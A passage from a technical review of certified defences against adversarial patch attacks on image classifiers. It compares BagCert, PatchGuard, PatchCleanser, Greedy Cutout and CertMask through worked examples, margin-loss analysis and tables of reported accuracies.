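Each loss should therefore be tested with the same number of settings, using several values of *M* for one and several temperatures for the other. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev), a benchmark of certified training methods for small changes to the whole image, criticizes papers for often comparing methods under different schedules and certification procedures, with poorly tuned settings. The settings should be chosen on held-out training images, and the final comparison should use the test set.

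A single pair of accuracies per loss would also be misleading, because both *M* and the temperature trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. The experiment should compare whole curves of clean against certified accuracy. It should certify with both Condition 3.2 and Condition 3.3, because the recount depends on where the votes are, and two losses that produce the same total lead could spread it differently over the image.

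Each setting also needs several training runs. For Lipschitz networks, replacing cross-entropy with a better loss raised certified accuracy by about one to three points, and an effect of that size would be easy to miss with a single run per setting. Metzen and Yatsura don't report how much their main results vary between runs, so it is unclear how many runs would be enough.

Cross-entropy could be the better choice on ImageNet, with its thousand classes, even if the margin loss is better with ten. BagCert's loss needed the one-hot penalty on ImageNet to prevent the votes from collapsing into a tie, and cross-entropy doesn't favour ties in the same way.

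Another test would take much less compute because it needs no new training. Anyone with a trained block-voting network could save its votes on the CIFAR-10 test images and use them to certify the images again by Condition 3.2. If certified accuracy rose by about three points, as in BagCert, the two methods would be about equal in accuracy, and BagCert's remaining advantage over block voting would be its speed.

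### Later uses of BagCert

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published either experiment, independently replicated BagCert's training, or used its loss in a later defence. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) praises BagCert for making certification part of the training objective, but repeats the original accuracy claims and timings and adds no measurements.

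BagCert's certificate has had more influence than its loss. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues discussed it, along with similar conditions from Clipped BagNet and *PatchGuard*, as the starting point for their certificates for a classifier's top *k* answers. Their argument starts from the votes, so it works for any training method.

Researchers probably neglected the loss partly because more accurate defences soon appeared that don't need networks with small receptive fields. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which classifies masked copies of an image, reported a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with a masking defence and with a voting defence from *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024). All were built on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and combine information from all of them, so the output for one square can depend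 on the whole image. BagCert's loss needs local votes from a single run, which an ordinary transformer doesn't provide.

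## Can a classifier trained in the ordinary way be certified afterwards?

BagCert builds its certificate into the training. Two other defences, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, can start from a trained network and change only the last step, which combines the network's local scores into one answer. Both use BagNet, a network similar to BagCert's that Brendel and Bethge designed in 2019 to make image classification easier to interpret. BagNet is usually trained with cross-entropy loss.

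BagNet-17 has receptive fields 17 pixels wide and one output location every 8 pixels in each direction, so a 224 × 224 pixel image gives a 26 × 26 map. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image, can reach at most 6 × 6 = 36 of these 676 locations, or about 5%.

### Why averaging fails

BagNet averages each class's local scores over all locations. These scores have no upper limit, so a single location can outweigh all the others. Suppose an image of a stop sign gives a row of six locations, and a patch can affect any two adjacent ones.

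| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| "Yield" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

If a patch raises the "yield" score at location 1 to 1,000, the sum for "yield" becomes 1,040 and the classifier outputs "yield", even though the other five locations still favour "stop" or are tied.

Real attacks work in much the same way. *PatchGuard* describes attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network with large receptive fields, using patches that covered 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, 44% of the local predictions were still right under attack, but the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of images because the patches produced extremely large local scores for the wrong class.

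### Clipping every score

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, limit how much any location can contribute. They replace each local score *u* with

tanh(0.05*u* − 1),

where tanh is a smooth, rising function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0, and a score of 40 becomes 0.76. A score of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1.

At a location the patch reaches, the attacker can at worst push the correct class down to −1 and a rival up to 1, so the correct class trails by at most 2 there. If the patch reaches *k* locations, they cost the correct class at most 2*k* in total. Let δ be its lead over the strongest rival at all the other locations, after clipping. The image is certified if

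δ > 2*k*

for every place where the patch could be. This has the same form as BagCert's recount. BagCert's threshold is *k* instead of 2*k* because its step function limits each score to 0 or 1, a range half as wide.

In the example, "stop" leads by 0.76 − (−0.76) = 1.52 at locations 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the classes tie at locations 3 and 5. A patch on locations 1 and 2 leaves δ = 3.05, but *k* = 2 requires more than 4, so Clipped BagNet can't certify this image.

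The constants 0.05 and 1 have to suit the scale of the network's scores. If training had produced scores half as large, BagNet with plain averaging would give the same answers, but after clipping, "stop" would lead by only 0.76 at location 1. The cross-entropy loss does not keep the scores at a scale that suits the clipping function.

### Masking the strongest window

PatchGuard leaves large scores as they are but removes the region where they are most concentrated. Its rule, called robust masking, uses a window as large as the largest region a patch can reach. For each class separately, the defence

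1. replaces negative local scores with 0,
2. finds the window where the class has the highest total score, and
3. removes that window and adds up the remaining scores.

The prediction is the class with the highest remaining sum. On the clean stop sign, "stop" loses its scores at locations 1 and 2 and has 120 left. "Yield" loses one of its two scores of 20 and has 20 left.

An attacker gains little by producing large scores in the attacked window, because the defence removes the window with the highest total. For a rival class, let *t* be the total score outside the attacked window, *e* the total inside it, and *e*′ the total in the window that the defence removes. The class's remaining score is *t* + *e* − *e*′. Since the attacked window is one of the candidates for removal, *e*′ is at least *e*, so the remaining score is at most *t*, whatever the patch contains.

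The correct class can lose two windows. The attacker can reduce its scores in the attacked window to 0, and the defence then removes its best remaining window, whose total we call *b*. (Without step 1, the attacker could also write a hugely negative score for the correct class, which the mask would not remove.) The certificate requires, for every window and every rival *c*,

*t*(*y*) − *b* > *t*(*c*).

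*PatchGuard*'s published algorithm also accepts equality, which is safe only if ties go to the correct class.

| Attacked locations | "Stop" outside them, *t*(*y*) | Best remaining window, *b* | "Stop" keeps at least | "Yield" keeps at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 and 3 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 and 4 | 140 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 and 5 | 140 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 and 6 | 140 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

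"Stop" wins in every row, so PatchGuard certifies the image that Clipped BagNet could not. If the attacker sets the "yield" score at location 1 to 1,000, the defence removes that score and leaves 40. If the attacker sets it to only 20, the total for "yield" is 60, and the defence removes one window with a score of 20, which again leaves 40.

Clipping can also succeed where masking fails. An example is a row of ten locations where "stop" scores 40 everywhere and "yield" scores 0 except for two isolated scores of 300, with a patch that can cover one location. On the clean image, masking removes one of the large scores and the prediction is "stop". But an attacker can add a third score of 300 at another location, and after masking "yield" still has 600 while "stop" has at most 360. Clipping reduces each 300 to about 1, so the image is easily certified.

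### What ordinary training costs

PatchGuard's best-known results come from networks given its extra training with a mask. *PatchGuard* also reports results without this step, which show how much worse ordinary training does. The patches cover 2% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette and are 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Defence | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
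|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet, ordinary training | 49.5%, 7.1% | 94.9%, 60.9% | 84.2%, 9.3% |
| PatchGuard, ordinary training | 54.4%, 13.3% | 93.9%, 83.8% | 82.6%, 31.7% |
| PatchGuard, masked training | 54.6%, 26.0% | 95.0%, 86.7% | 83.9%, 47.3% |

An ordinarily trained network can be certified afterwards, and this works well on ten easy classes. But on ImageNet, masked training nearly doubles certified accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The network was capable of classifying those additional images robustly, but cross-entropy did not train it to use evidence from enough of the image.

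A network trained to average local scores can depend on a few very large ones. According to *PatchGuard*, few local predictions are correct when receptive fields are small, so those few need large scores to decide the answer. Clipping the scores therefore removes useful information. Limiting an ordinary BagNet-17's scores to between 0 and 5 lowers its clean accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9% on ImageNette and from 85.4% to 64.5% on CIFAR-10.

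Replacing the scores with one vote per location also lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, masking certified 47.3% of images with BagNet's raw scores but 34.6% with votes. BagCert also counts votes and certifies 60%, but it trains its network with the step function in place. *PatchGuard* reports that BagNet performed poorly even when trained with votes, so BagCert's success probably depends on how it trains the network, including the substitute gradient and the freedom to vote for several classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin loss.

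By contrast, raw scores did worst for Levine and Feizi's column voters, which are trained to classify each column separately. Robust masking certified 39.0% of CIFAR-10 images using their raw scores, 56.8% using their votes and 57.7% using their probabilities. Ordinary column voting certified 56.2%, so masking added little. A defender who certifies a finished network has to choose the kind of score that its training made reliable.

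The ImageNet results also weaken the case for BagCert's loss. Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert certified 22.9% of ImageNet images, more than any earlier defence, but PatchGuard certified 26.0% for patches of the same size. They presumably compared BagCert with an earlier version of PatchGuard, since the current PatchGuard paper discusses BagCert as later work. The two networks differ in much more than the loss, but PatchGuard clearly did not need a margin loss to get the better result.

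### Settings chosen after training

Metzen and Yatsura object that both defences have settings that need careful tuning after training. The objection fits Clipped BagNet better than PatchGuard. PatchGuard's robust masking has no scale to tune, because doubling all the scores also doubles every sum it compares and leaves its answers unchanged.

PatchGuard does have a detection threshold *T*, and it removes a window only if the window contains more than a share *T* of the class's total evidence. A patch that stays below the threshold is not masked, and a rival can then keep up to *t*/(1 − *T*) instead of *t*. On CIFAR-10, raising *T* from 0 to 0.2 reduced certified accuracy from 47.3% to 14.8% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 80.5%. But *PatchGuard* uses *T* = 0 for all data sets and networks, which leaves little to tune apart from the kind of score and the size of the window.

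As with a voting threshold, a defender can try a new window without retraining the network. Masking also takes little time, raising BagNet-17's running time on ImageNette from 12.1 to 16.6 milliseconds per image.

### Patches larger than the mask

Salman and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a PatchGuard model has a fixed mask, so its certified accuracy is 0% against any patch larger than the mask is designed to cover. On ImageNet, a model with a mask for 2% patches certifies 26.0% of images against those patches and none against 3% patches. Column voting avoids this sudden drop because a larger patch only increases the vote lead needed for certification.

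The cliff exists because BagNet's scores have no upper limit. If a patch in the six-location example affected three neighbouring locations, the attacker could set the "yield" score to 1,000 at each. The mask would remove two of these scores, and the third would determine the prediction.

A defender can respond by choosing a larger mask from the start. *PatchGuard* gives the cost on ImageNette:

| Mask made for patches up to | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patches | Certified, 2% patches | Certified, 3% patches |
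|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 0% |
| 3% | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Using a mask made for patches of 4.5% lowers certified accuracy against the smaller patches by at most three points. These figures rely on a tighter proof for small patches. When the mask is larger than the region a patch can reach, it also removes some of the rival class's genuine evidence, so the evidence left for that class is less than *t*.

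Certified accuracy falls more on CIFAR-10. A mask made for 8-by-8 patches lowers it from 63.8% to 52.8% against 2-by-2 patches, and from 47.3% to 41.7% against 5-by-5 patches. For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues list 19.7% at all three patch sizes for the model with the 3% mask. They carry over the certificate for the largest patch, so the model's true certified accuracy against smaller patches is probably higher.

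A larger mask answers the objection only if the defender can name a maximum patch size, but it isn't strictly necessary when local scores have an upper limit. Salman and colleagues also report 0% for PatchGuard with column voters on CIFAR-10, where each local score is a probability between 0 and 1. If a patch reaches three more columns than the mask removes, a mask inside the attacked region leaves only three attacked columns, so the rival class can keep a score of at most *t* + 3. An image is safe if the correct class keeps more than that. PatchGuard's proof doesn't cover this case, so the 0% reflects a missing proof rather than a successful attack.

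The mask also has to fit the patch's shape. *PatchGuard* tested rectangles from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16 pixels, each with a mask fitted to it, and certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0% and 80.7%. A single mask that covered both extremes would have to be at least 144 by 144 pixels, or 41% of the image, before adding the receptive field.

*DetectorGuard* points out that two separate patches are even harder for robust masking, because one window may cover only one of them. PatchGuard could instead remove the highest individual scores wherever they are, but the correct class would then lose more of its own evidence. With clipping, the proof only needs to count the locations that either patch can reach.

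### A margin loss for masking

Metzen and Yatsura suggest combining BagCert's training with PatchGuard's masking and developing a certificate and a loss for the combination, but they leave this to future work. The certificate is the easier part because BagCert's Condition 3.1 already covers monotone ways of combining votes, and masking is one of them. After masking, a class keeps the smallest sum that removing any single window would leave, and raising a vote never lowers that sum.

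For square patches of one size, masking would also certify every image that BagCert's recount certifies. The recount requires *t*(*y*) − *t*(*c*) to exceed the number of locations in the attacked window. Masking requires the same difference to exceed *b*, the number of votes for the correct class in one other window, and *b* can't be larger than the number of locations. A defender could replace the recount with masking in a trained BagCert network, although some clean predictions might change.

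A matching hinge loss would be

max(0, *M* − min(*t*(*y*) − *b* − *t*(*c*))),

where the minimum runs over all windows and rivals. In the stop sign example, the minimum is 60 − 40 = 20, from the patch on locations 1 and 2. As with BagCert's loss, the scores would need a fixed range. The window size is a harder problem. BagCert's loss averages easily over patch sizes because the size affects only the required lead. Under masking, it also affects *t* and *b*, so the average is no longer a simple function of one lead.

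PatchGuard's masked training partly prepares a classifier for certification. It hides one window of the correct class's evidence, while the certificate allows for the loss of two, and it has no target margin at which an image stops influencing training. Masked training needs all of an image's local scores at once, so *PatchGuard* uses it for BagNet but not for column voters, where scoring every column at each training step would take too much computation.

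## How does masking the image certify, and what training suits it?

PatchCleanser hides part of the image, so it works with any classifier, including one whose every output depends on the whole image. PatchGuard needs a network with small receptive fields because it removes part of the network's map of local scores. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier correctly labels every masked copy in a fixed set. Training on masked images can prepare the classifier for this.

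### A mask for every patch

PatchCleanser needs a set of masks such that, wherever an allowed patch is placed, at least one mask covers it completely. One mask per patch location would work, but a patch 32 pixels wide has 193² = 37,249 possible locations in a 224-by-224 image. Making the masks slightly larger than the patch greatly reduces the number needed.

In one dimension, let the patch be *n* pixels wide and let neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart. The masks leave no gap if their width is

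*w* = *n* + *s* − 1.

A mask that starts at pixel *t* covers every patch that starts between *t* and *t* + *s* − 1, and the next mask covers the patches that start from *t* + *s* onwards. In two dimensions, the masks form a grid.

By default, *PatchCleanser* uses six positions in each direction, which gives 36 masks. For the 32-pixel patch, *s* is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the image. Four masks are enough if each is 128 pixels wide, but then each hides a third of the image. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 62.2% with 36 masks and 44.3% with four. Each image took 672 milliseconds with 36 masks and 79 with four, compared with 17 for the transformer alone.

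The defender can change the masks to protect against other patch shapes or multiple patches. Six mask shapes cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares only. To protect against two separate patches, the defender replaces each mask in the set with a combination of two masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

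The guarantee doesn't cover a patch too large for the masks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, propose estimating the patch size from the attacked image by repeating the masking with smaller and smaller masks. They assume that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. An attacker could design a patch that works only when most of it is visible, and the method would then underestimate the patch's size. Assuming a generous size from the start is safer. In *PatchCleanser*'s tests, overestimating the size barely changed clean accuracy, while certified accuracy fell gradually.

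### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser classifies an image in up to three steps.

1. It classifies one copy of the image for each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it looks at each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. It leaves that mask in place, adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and classifies the results. If all these answers match the first mask's answer, it returns that answer.
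3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a stop sign, and only mask 15 covers the whole patch. The patch makes the classifier label most of the other masked copies "yield" and five of them "speed limit".

| First mask | Answer with one mask | Answers with a second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 masks | "Yield" | Not needed | Most common answer |
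| 5 masks | "Speed limit" | "Stop" when mask 15 is the second mask | Rejected |
| Mask 15 | "Stop" | "Stop" with all 36 | Returned |

The defence returns "stop", although only one of the 36 first-round answers was right. A vote count would have returned "yield".

### Why the answer must be right

Let *y* be the correct class of a clean image. *PatchCleanser* defines two-mask correctness to mean that the classifier predicts *y* when the image is covered by any pair of masks from the set, including the same mask twice. If this holds, the defence returns *y* on every patched version of the image.

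To prove this, take any allowed patch and a mask *c* that covers it. Once *c* is in place, the patched image and the clean image are identical. The classifier therefore answers *y* on every copy that includes *c*, whether *c* is alone, the first mask or the second mask. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

- **Step 1.** If all first-round answers agree, they agree with the answer for *c*, which is *y*.
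- **Step 2.** If a minority answer passes the test, it agrees with the copy that has *c* as its second mask, so it is *y*.
- **Step 3.** Suppose the most common answer is wrong. Then *c* gave a minority answer, *y*, and all its second-round answers were also *y*. The defence would have returned *y* in step 2, so it can't reach step 3 with a wrong answer.

Checking an image for this certificate requires classifying it under every pair of masks. For 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues count 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, since both orders of a pair hide the same pixels, plus the 36 single masks, for a total of 666. In operation, a clean image usually needs far fewer classifications, because the defence stops after 36 if the answers agree.

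One round would be enough to detect an attack. If the classifier is right on every singly masked copy of the clean image, the copy with *c* gives the right answer under attack, so a wrong answer can never be unanimous. Minority Reports, a defence that works this way, certified up to 74.3% of images with the same masks on ImageNet, but the attacker can make it raise an alarm every time. The second round allows PatchCleanser to give an answer.

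An appendix to *PatchCleanser* describes a faster second round with the same certificate. The defence compares the current candidate mask with a second mask that gave a different answer, by classifying the copy with both masks in place. If the result matches the second mask's answer, the defence eliminates the candidate; otherwise, it eliminates the second mask. A mask with a wrong answer can't eliminate mask *c*, because the classifier labels every copy that includes *c* as *y*. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 classifications. This variant had slightly lower clean accuracy, because it accepts a minority answer on less evidence.

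### Can one round be enough?

*CertMask* drops the second round and covers each patch location with several masks. A mask of width *w* covers a patch of width *n* exactly when the patch's centre is at least *n*/2 from every edge of the mask, so the allowed centres form a square of side *w* − *n*. By the paper's coverage theorem, the defender therefore needs at least *kL*²/(*w* − *n*)² masks to cover every location in a square image of width *L* at least *k* times.

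The main experiments use *k* = 6, with three overlapping masks horizontally and two vertically. This layout needs

3*L*/(*w* − *n*) × 2*L*/(*w* − *n*) masks, with each factor rounded up.

*CertMask* reports 75.5% certified accuracy for a vision transformer on ImageNet with 2% patches, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, the figures are 96.4% and 89.1%. It also claims to need much less computation, because its number of classifications grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows quadratically.

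With these settings, however, CertMask needs many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 classifications per image. PatchCleanser needs 666 at worst, and its faster variant needs 71. *CertMask* reports no running times, so its claimed saving is unmeasured.

*CertMask*'s guarantee has a more serious problem, because none of its theorems shows that the published rule returns the right class. The theorems concern only how many masks cover a patch. If all masked copies agree on an answer, the rule returns it. If they disagree and one class appears exactly *k* times, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer.

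As a counterexample, suppose the classifier is right on every masked copy of a clean stop sign, and exactly six masks cover the patch. Under attack, the classifier still answers "stop" on those six copies. The patch is at least partly visible in the other 1,170, so the coverage theorem doesn't constrain the classifier's answers on them. If it answers "stop" on one of them and "yield" on the rest, "stop" appears seven times. No class appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "yield". PatchCleanser avoids this by testing each minority answer with a second mask. Its proof requires the classifier to be correct under pairs of masks, a condition CertMask never checks.

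The results suggest that CertMask counts an image as certified when the classifier is right on every copy with one mask applied. For 3% patches on ImageNet, CertMask reports 78.6% certified accuracy whether it uses each mask once or six times, as one would expect if repeated copies add nothing to the test. Being right on every singly masked copy proves detection, as in Minority Reports, but it doesn't prove recovery of the right answer. Without a further proof, CertMask's figures are not certified accuracies in the sense used for PatchCleanser.

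### The certificate as a margin condition

None of these papers writes the masking certificate in terms of margins, but the translation is direct. Let *m*(*i*, *j*) be the score margin on the clean image with masks *i* and *j* in place. PatchCleanser certifies an image if

min *m*(*i*, *j*) > 0, where the minimum runs over all 666 pairs.

BagCert needs a margin of more than twice the number of votes a patch can reach. With masking, any positive margin is enough, because the attacker can't change the scores on a copy where a mask covers the patch. The proof holds even if the attacker controls all the other copies. A larger patch requires wider masks rather than a larger margin.

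A matching hinge loss would be

max(0, *M* − min *m*(*i*, *j*)).

In this loss, *M* is only a safety buffer, whereas in BagCert it corresponds to a range of patch sizes. *M* still requires scores with a fixed scale.

Another option is the largest cross-entropy over all pairs. The share of training images without a certificate is then at most the average of this loss divided by log 2, as with Chiang and colleagues' interval loss.

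Averaging over pairs gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose that for one image, a network has a loss of 0.01 on 665 pairs but is wrong on the last pair, with a loss of 3, so its average loss is about 0.014. For another image, it has a loss of 0.1 on every pair, so the correct class always has a probability of about 90%. Only the second image has a certificate, although its average loss is about seven times as high. An error rate of 0.1% over all pairs could leave as many as two thirds of the images without a certificate.

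### Training with random masks

Even so, training on random masks helps a lot. *PatchCleanser* uses Cutout, an existing technique that hides random squares in training images. *PatchCleanser* places two 128-by-128-pixel squares at random in each 224-by-224 image and trains the network for ten passes over the training set. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy for 2% patches on ImageNet and 2.4% patches on the other two datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, each centred on one digit.

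| Test set | Network | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 81.1%, 41.6% | 81.6%, 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 83.6%, 59.4% | 83.9%, 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.3%, 39.4% | 97.8%, 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.9%, 77.5% | 98.7%, 89.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 96.6%, 0.9% | 96.9%, 65.3% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.3%, 18.4% | 97.8%, 71.7% |

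Clean accuracy rose in every row. The gain was smallest for the transformer on ImageNet, which already classified images with hidden pixels fairly well. On SVHN, the ResNet without Cutout classified 96.6% of the digits correctly but had almost no certificates, probably because a mask can hide the part that distinguishes one digit from another.

### Greedy Cutout

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, train on the pair of masks that gives the highest loss. Finding this pair exactly would take 666 classifications for every training image at every pass, so they approximate it with a method called Greedy Cutout:

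1. Classify the image with each of the 36 masks and keep the mask with the highest cross-entropy.
2. Leave that mask in place, try each of the other 35 as a second mask, and again keep the one with the highest cross-entropy.
3. Train the network on the image with both masks in place.

The search takes 36 + 35 = 71 classifications. A faster version uses two grids, one with nine masks 100 pixels wide and one with 36 masks 69 pixels wide. Four small masks together cover each large one. Each round tries the nine large masks and then only the four small masks that cover the worst large one. That takes 13 classifications per round, or 26 for the two rounds. The faster version produces two training images, one with a pair of large masks and one with a pair of small ones.

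The greedy search can miss the worst pair. Suppose masks A and B each hide one wheel of a bicycle and mask C hides its frame. The loss is 0.2 with A or B alone and 0.5 with C alone, so the search keeps C. Adding A or B then raises the loss to 0.7. The search never tries A and B together, which would raise the loss to 3.

Such misses seem to matter little in practice. The table shows the certified accuracy of a ResNet with 36 masks against 3% patches on ImageNet and 2.4% patches on the other two datasets.

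| Masks in training | Extra classifications per image | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0 | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
| Random pairs from both grids | 0 | 50.3% | 77.1% | 56.7% |
| Greedy, both grids | 26 | 56.6% | 84.3% | 67.5% |
| Greedy, 36 masks | 71 | 57.6% | 84.9% | 69.5% |
| Full search, 36 masks | 666 | not reported | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Training with random pairs of masks from the defence's own grids did no better overall than training with Cutout, whose squares differ in size and can lie anywhere. Matching the training masks to the certificate therefore isn't enough by itself, and the improvement comes from choosing difficult pairs. This supports the worst-pair objective, even though the search only approximates it.

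The gains are smaller for the vision transformer on ImageNet. With the 26-step version, certified accuracy rose from 65.2% to 65.6% for 1% patches, from 61.2% to 63.1% for 2% patches and from 58.1% to 62.3% for 3% patches. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the same network's clean accuracy didn't fall, and its certified accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.0%.

The SVHN gain also depends on the baseline. Saha and colleagues measured 55.5% for a ResNet trained with Cutout, but *PatchCleanser* reports 65.3% for the same kind of network and patch size. The 26-step version gains about two points over the higher figure, instead of twelve over the lower one. On the other data sets, the two papers' baselines agree to within about a point.

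### Traffic signs with a hidden centre

Traffic signs make masking harder because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena and colleagues tested this on a German benchmark with 43 kinds of sign, using 36 masks for patches covering 2.4% of the image. A small convolutional network trained without masks misclassified about 3% of images when the mask was at the border, and between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test had a certificate.

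The four central masks appear in 138 of the 666 pairs, and a wrong prediction on any one pair prevents certification. This is how a ResNet-50 that classified 99.2% of unmasked signs correctly could have a certified accuracy of only 4.8%.

Mask-aware training applies two masks from the defence's own set to every training image and minimises the cross-entropy. It draws one mask uniformly from all 36, and the other from the 16 interior masks half the time and from all 36 otherwise. The rest of the defence stays the same, so PatchCleanser's proof still applies. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network. Clean accuracy with the defence fell by 2.4 and 0.6 points respectively.

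The sampling bias probably explains little of this gain, since it raises the share of training images with at least one of the four central masks only from 21% to 27%. Saxena and colleagues did not test training without the bias. They compared their method with a network trained without masks, whereas *PatchCleanser* normally uses Cutout. Cutout alone had raised certified accuracy on SVHN from 0.9% to 65.3%, so it might have roughly matched their method on traffic signs. The experiment shows that traffic-sign classifiers need training with masks, but not that these masks work better than others.

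The trained network must be using something other than the hidden symbol. A mask 9 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image may leave parts of the digits visible, and Saxena and colleagues say the bias makes the network rely on cues near the edge. They don't identify these cues or report how many speed-limit signs the trained network certifies. If the network relies on details of the photographs, such as the background, the certificates would still be valid for the test images, but certified accuracy might be lower on photographs from other roads.

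### Would an explicit margin loss help?

None of these methods uses an explicit margin loss. Greedy Cutout and mask-aware training use cross-entropy, and CertMask reuses PatchCleanser's Cutout training. Cross-entropy is a soft margin loss, so Greedy Cutout already comes close to training on the smallest margin.

The pair with the highest cross-entropy isn't always the one with the smallest margin. Suppose that on one masked copy the correct class trails its only serious rival by 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.74. On another copy it leads three rivals by 0.6 each, which gives a loss of 0.97. Greedy Cutout would train on the second copy, which the network already classifies correctly, whereas a search for the smallest margin would choose the first, where the misclassification prevents certification. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so many rivals can add to the loss, and the difference may matter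 more there than on CIFAR-10.

A hinge loss would also stop training on an image once its worst pair of masks reached the target *M*. But it would not solve the problem of small objects. Saha and colleagues note that when two masks hide an object completely, no certificate is possible with that set of masks. A search for the worst pair tends to pick pairs that hide the object, and the network can then reduce its loss only by guessing from the background or memorising the image. This may be one reason why Greedy Cutout lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet.

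The ramp loss has no gradient on wrong answers, so it would ignore these copies. It would also ignore copies that the network gets only narrowly wrong, where training could most easily produce a new certificate. A loss for masking would need to distinguish between the two, for example by reducing the gradient only when the correct class is far behind.

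## How do the certified defences compare?

On ImageNet, certified accuracy against square patches covering 2% of the image rose from 14.0% with column voting in 2020 to 63.1% with PatchCleanser and Greedy Cutout in 2023. Neither defence uses an explicit margin loss. The networks, the certificates and the training images all changed over those years, so the rise alone doesn't show which change mattered most.

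The table lists the main defences that certify a correct answer, ending with results from 2025 and 2026. One of them is PatchCURE, in which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) save time by applying PatchCleanser's masks to a network's internal features. Accuracy cells give clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The last column gives the time to classify an image. If a cell has no unit, the time is a multiple of what an undefended network of the same kind needs.

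| Defence | Certificate | Training objective | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, 2020 | Lower bound on every lead | Cross-entropy on the bounds | Infeasible | 47.8%, 30.3% | 1 |
| Column voting, 2020 | Vote lead | Ordinary loss, one column at a time | 44.4%, 14.0% | 83.8%, 57.6% | 223 |
| Clipped BagNet, 2020 | Lead in clipped scores | Cross-entropy | 49.5%, 7.1% | 84.2%, 9.3% | 5 |
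| PatchGuard, 2020 | Lead after masking | Cross-entropy with one window hidden | 54.6%, 26.0% | 83.9%, 47.3% | 5 |
| BagCert, 2021 | Vote lead, recounted for each location | Margin loss | 22.9% certified | 86%, 60% | 8 ms per image |
| Column voting with a ViT-B transformer, 2021 | Vote lead | Ordinary loss, one column at a time | 69.3%, 38.3% | 90.8%, 67.6% (4 × 4) | 33 |
| PatchCleanser, 2021 | Right under every pair of masks | Cross-entropy, random masks | 83.9%, 62.1% | 98.7%, 89.1% | 40 |
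| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout, 2023 | Right under every pair of masks | Cross-entropy, difficult pairs of masks | 63.1% certified | 92.0% certified | 40 |
| PatchCURE, 2023 | Right under every pair of feature masks | Ordinary loss | 81.4%, 53.4% | 98.2%, 80.9% (2% patch) | Adjustable |
| CertMask, 2025 | Right under every single mask | Cross-entropy, random masks | 84.5%, 75.5% (unproven) | 98.8%, 96.4% (unproven) | 1,176 classifications |
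| MRCert, 2026 | Right under every set of three masks | Same as PatchCURE | 81.3%, 39.5% | 97.6%, 67.4% (2% patch) | Not reported |

The run times for column voting, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard come from Salman and colleagues. The accuracies for PatchCURE and MRCert come from Zhou and colleagues, who reran PatchCURE for their comparison.

*CertMask* has the highest figure of the past two years, but its theorems don't prove that the defence recovers the right answer. MRCert has a stronger guarantee but a lower certified accuracy. The highest proven figure in the table is therefore still from 2023, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still cites PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

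### Why the rows are hard to compare

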